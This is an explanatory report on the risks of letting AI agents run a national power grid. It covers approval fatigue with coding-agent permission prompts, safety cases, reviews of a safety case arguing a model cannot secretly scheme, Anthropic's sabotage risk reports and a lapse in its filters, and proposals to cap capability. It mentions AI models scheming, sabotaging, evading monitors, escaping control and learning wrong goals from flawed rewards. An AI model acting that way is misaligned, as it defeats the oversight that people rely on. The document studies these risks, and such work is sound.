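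In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared teams of these agents against a single coordinator that served everyone. When agents shared a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at all during the run, compared with 10% in teams of 16.

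Some failures came from timing. In one setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as an early meal because of medication. The user's own agent or another one nearly always sent the request to the agent that made the final booking, but that agent had the request in view at the time of booking in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% in reruns without it.

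Teams don't always do worse. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5 teams' success rate at fitting in urgent patients from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But each setting needed a different remedy, which the researchers developed by studying failures. The operator of a project that runs only once could do this only in simulation. The study also measured poor results more than harm. And because the parts of one operator's project would share a goal, the study is more relevant to neighbouring countries whose agents share a grid.

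### What approval costs

Splitting a problem and approving each step requires people to do some of the work that delegation would have saved them. At one minute per step, approving a grid agent's roughly 105,000 steps a year would take 1,750 hours, or about one engineer's working year. Most operators could afford to hire an engineer for this, but the engineer would probably stop concentrating.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 that it let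 through. Using both would have stopped just under 90%, which reduces the risk about tenfold, so an operator who needs a thousandfold reduction would need other safeguards. The testers were not working on their own projects, so engineers might take more care with a real grid, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

People seem to examine plans more carefully than single steps. Users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. An operator could therefore have engineers approve each day's plan, approve any irreversible step before the agent takes it, and review the other steps afterwards.

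Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, based on nearly a million actions that a Claude model classified. If the share were the same on a grid, engineers would have to approve 840 such steps a year and could spend two hours on each in the same 1,750 hours. But about half of the classified actions were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. A step on a grid is reversible in practice only if someone can undo it before it does harm. Engineers can reconnect a line, but perhaps not within the 24 seconds the Iberian blackout took to unfold.

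### Competition and cheap checking

Competition may push operators to hand over the whole problem anyway. According to Anthropic, business users who let the automated check replace their own approval complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because keener users are more likely to switch. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Larger problems also get less supervision, since people have some part in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

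Drexler expects competition to have this effect only on decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles. For slower, strategic decisions, he argues that an AI system able to decide well could instead offer people several good options, and that choosing among them takes little time. AI could also make checking easier by criticising plans and monitoring their progress. When many copies of a system are in use, one person's correction can improve them all.

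The coding data fit this prediction fairly well. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps, but they interrupt the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Users in general still reject many plans. They appear to be giving up control over steps while keeping some control over direction. Drexler's argument is weaker when owners want an agent to pursue an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, and he concedes that such agents present especially difficult problems.

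A grid also requires fast decisions that can cause a disaster. The operator would have to approve rules for these decisions in advance and let automatic equipment apply them.

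## Safety cases and how much risk is acceptable

An operator who approves rules for a grid agent in advance has to decide how much risk is acceptable under those rules. Aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries made such decisions long before AI. Their regulators set limits on risk rather than requiring a guarantee that no accident will ever happen. The company that creates the risk has to argue in writing that it stays within those limits.

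### Numerical limits and the duty to go further

In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator produce a safety case, in which it identifies the hazards of its own platform and shows that it has dealt with them. Before this became a requirement, inspectors mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. Reviewers of a safety case look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claim even if the evidence is accurate.

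British law also requires companies to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even when it is already within a numerical limit. The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, after part of a mine roadway fell and killed a miner. An employer may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a blackout would cost €2 billion, and new equipment would cut its yearly probability from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. It would save €100,000 a year on average, or €2 million over 20 years. At a price of €3 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it. At €200 million, the operator could refuse to buy it. British regulators have never fixed the point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so operators and inspectors have to argue about the prices in between.

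| Regulator | Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| US and European aviation authorities | One kind of system failure that would probably destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | An accident at a site kills a particular person living nearby | 1 in 10,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in a million |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | An accident at a site kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million |
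| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |

Regulators based the aviation figure on past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident in a million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours and divided that by an assumed 100 kinds of dangerous failure, which gave a limit of one in a billion hours for each kind. But they don't apply this limit to design mistakes in software, because nobody can measure such small probabilities for them. Instead, they require a stricter development process where the consequences would be worse. An agent's policy is software, so aviation offers no precedent for showing that it meets that limit.

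A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

### A safety case for the grid agent

Suppose the operator claims that the agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a national blackout over the next year. The case might rest on three narrower claims.

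| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| No command sets a voltage target above 420 kilovolts | A computer-checked proof about the command filter | A command reaches the grid by a route that avoids the filter |
| No permitted sequence of commands starts a chain of failures | 100,000 simulated years without a blackout | Real generators disconnect at a lower voltage than simulated ones |
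| Staff can take over within five minutes | Monthly drills | The grid collapses in less than one minute |

The claim about sequences of commands is the weakest, because it depends on the simulator. Suppose engineers see a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong about high voltages, and that the agent would then have a one in 100 chance of causing a blackout. This alone adds a risk of 0.05 × 0.01, or five in 10,000, which is five times the limit. Simulating more years would not reduce it. The engineers would have to bring the 5% below 1%, for instance by testing real generators. If they can't, the drills offer little protection, since the Iberian grid collapsed in 24 seconds.

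### Safety cases for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI. It asks developers to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Developers first define the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the models. They list unacceptable outcomes and justify their assumptions about the setting. Then they divide the system into parts and assess the risk from each part alone and from the parts together.

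The argument can take four forms:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it could not do so given the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. The safety case for a grid agent that can open transmission lines has to start at control, even if the agent is not very intelligent. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that evaluators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe.

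The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Its researchers have since helped publish sketches of safety cases for hypothetical systems. One, from January 2025, concerns an AI agent that might steal data from the company using it. Testers train a model to attempt the theft and measure how often the safeguards stop it. The developer must then argue that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work equally well in real use, and that it extrapolated cautiously from the test results. Another, from May 2025, uses debates between AI systems to argue that a model is honest. It assumes the model is used where some errors are tolerable, which excludes control of a national power grid.

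In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to the case, a model needs both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and tests suggest that Gemini lacks this combination.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they object that the argument never defines "severe harm" and leaves unclear whether the claim covers only the language model or also its tools and memory. They also dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more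 than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody hid anything in either case. The CrowdStrike outage passes the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss does not.

### What Anthropic's ratings leave out

Anthropic publishes risk reports about its activities as a whole. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from help with known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from help with new chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that the company's work passes a cost-benefit test for society.

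These ratings are words, so nobody can compare them with a nuclear limit or add them up. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%, and a 10% risk would be 10,000 times the British limit for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits the misalignment argument into separate claims, for example that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if it exists. Critics can see which claims to dispute, but they still cannot calculate the remaining risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report treats the other two dangers it covers, automated research and chemical and biological weapons, less formally.

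METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic's February rating of sabotage risk but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR said its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

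The August report also disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months on platforms where contractors rated the models' answers, as Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of unfiltered exchanges at 133 million. Anthropic later had a model scan them all, and people who reviewed the suspicious ones found no clearly worrying misuse. The company raised its risk rating for these weapons because it thought similar unknown problems had become more likely. It also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Safety cases should be revised as facts change, but the February ratings had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched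 off.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Some recent laws on frontier AI define how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper gives the thresholds as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Whether the Iberian blackout would pass the threshold for deaths depends on how they are counted, since confirmed deaths are well below 50 but the central estimate of excess deaths in Spain is far above it.

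California's SB 53 applies these thresholds only to harm from certain causes: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping the control of its developer or user. An agent that blacked out a country by mistake might fit none of these. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but it sets no maximum probability. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its risk reports and addresses the statutory definition elsewhere.

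### Small risks across many deployments

A limit on each deployment does not limit the total. If each deployment has an independent one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 100,000 deployments is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Over a million deployments, the total risk is 63%. To keep the total risk over 100,000 deployments at 1%, the limit for each deployment would need to be about one in 10 million.

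The 0.1% risk that Clymer and colleagues give as an example adds up across releases. If five developers each released four systems a year for ten years, and each release carried that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. A regulator therefore has to start from a total acceptable risk for all developers and divide it among them, much as aviation authorities divided theirs among kinds of failure. No company can do this alone, because it doesn't control how many systems its competitors release.

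### Whether any fixed risk is acceptable

A country can recover from a blackout and improve its grid, but people cannot learn from a permanent loss. Any constant yearly risk of such a loss, however small, makes it almost certain eventually. The total risk stays limited only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. For example, a risk of 1% this year that halves every year adds up to at most 2% over all time. This is a good argument against permanently allowing a risk of, say, 0.1% a year. It does not establish that only zero risk is acceptable, which is close to Yampolskiy's position on superintelligence.

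Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this to justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for future systems.

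Refusing all risk can also do harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. A one in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 800,000 expected deaths, so on these invented figures the delay is worthwhile if it removes that risk. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to 80,000 and the delay is not worthwhile. But if people also count the generations who would never be born, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs a year's delay. The disagreement over how much risk to accept is therefore partly about ethics, and better measurement of the risk would not end it.

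### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

A numerical limit is useful only if engineers can foresee most of the ways a system might fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems they can't. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it was shut, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Perrow considered such accidents inevitable where parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. Safety devices can make this worse by adding more parts. In 1966, a metal plate added to a reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

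The lapse at Anthropic fits this pattern, because a single internal setting switched off both the filters and the log of their alerts. Perrow classed power grids as systems in which trouble spreads fast but parts interact fairly predictably. An agent that rearranged a grid every five minutes would make those interactions less predictable.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low accident rates to constant training, overlapping checks, and a culture in which even junior crew can stop a landing. According to their high-reliability theory, good organisation can largely make up for dangerous technology.

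Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin caused the alarm there to signal nuclear-armed aircraft to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan found that Perrow's theory better explained the many near misses, although no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident.

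Both theories apply to the grid. Engineers could make routine switching very reliable because they would practise it thousands of times, as carrier crews practise landings, but they could not practise rebuilding the national network.

### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that preventing early failures may do more harm than good. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so giving her chalk would only make the fall worse. The argument about AI has four premises:

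1. A serious failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If the damage from a failure doubles every year, a measure that delays an inevitable failure by four years makes it 16 times as bad. If the measure might instead prevent the failure, it reduces the expected damage only when the chance of prevention is above 15 in 16, ignoring any benefits before the failure.

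Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators want to limit the damage when safety fails. Holists look beyond the first failure, since people may learn from it or gain enough from AI to justify the risk. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people, that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and that even a brief lapse becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful.

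These answers make perfect safety look unlikely, but they don't show that a serious failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. People don't have to allow a disaster to get a warning, because they can learn from much smaller incidents, as Anthropic did when it raised its misalignment rating.

The third premise describes a real danger. If a filter catches all of a grid agent's small mistakes, the operator may conclude that the agent is safe and give it control of the whole country's grid, where its first visible failure would be a national blackout. The operator could avoid this by counting the mistakes the filter catches and by requiring more evidence than a lack of visible failures before expanding the agent's control. More generally, the premise fails if people limit how powerful a system can become regardless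 of how safe it seems.

### A proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. For the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the models. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

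Their main metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability p to each next word or part of a word in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p over the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the loss of the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. He argues that this one number has tracked a very wide range of abilities.

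Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei prefers a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that he compared OpenAI's models using a capability score that Anthropic calculates from benchmarks.

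| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. He adds that a limit on loss alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong goal. He would combine capability scores with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

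His criticism of the choice of measure is convincing, but it does not weaken the case for having limits. A limit on capability would also do little to protect the grid operator, because a model far below that limit could still black out a country if it controlled the transmission lines.
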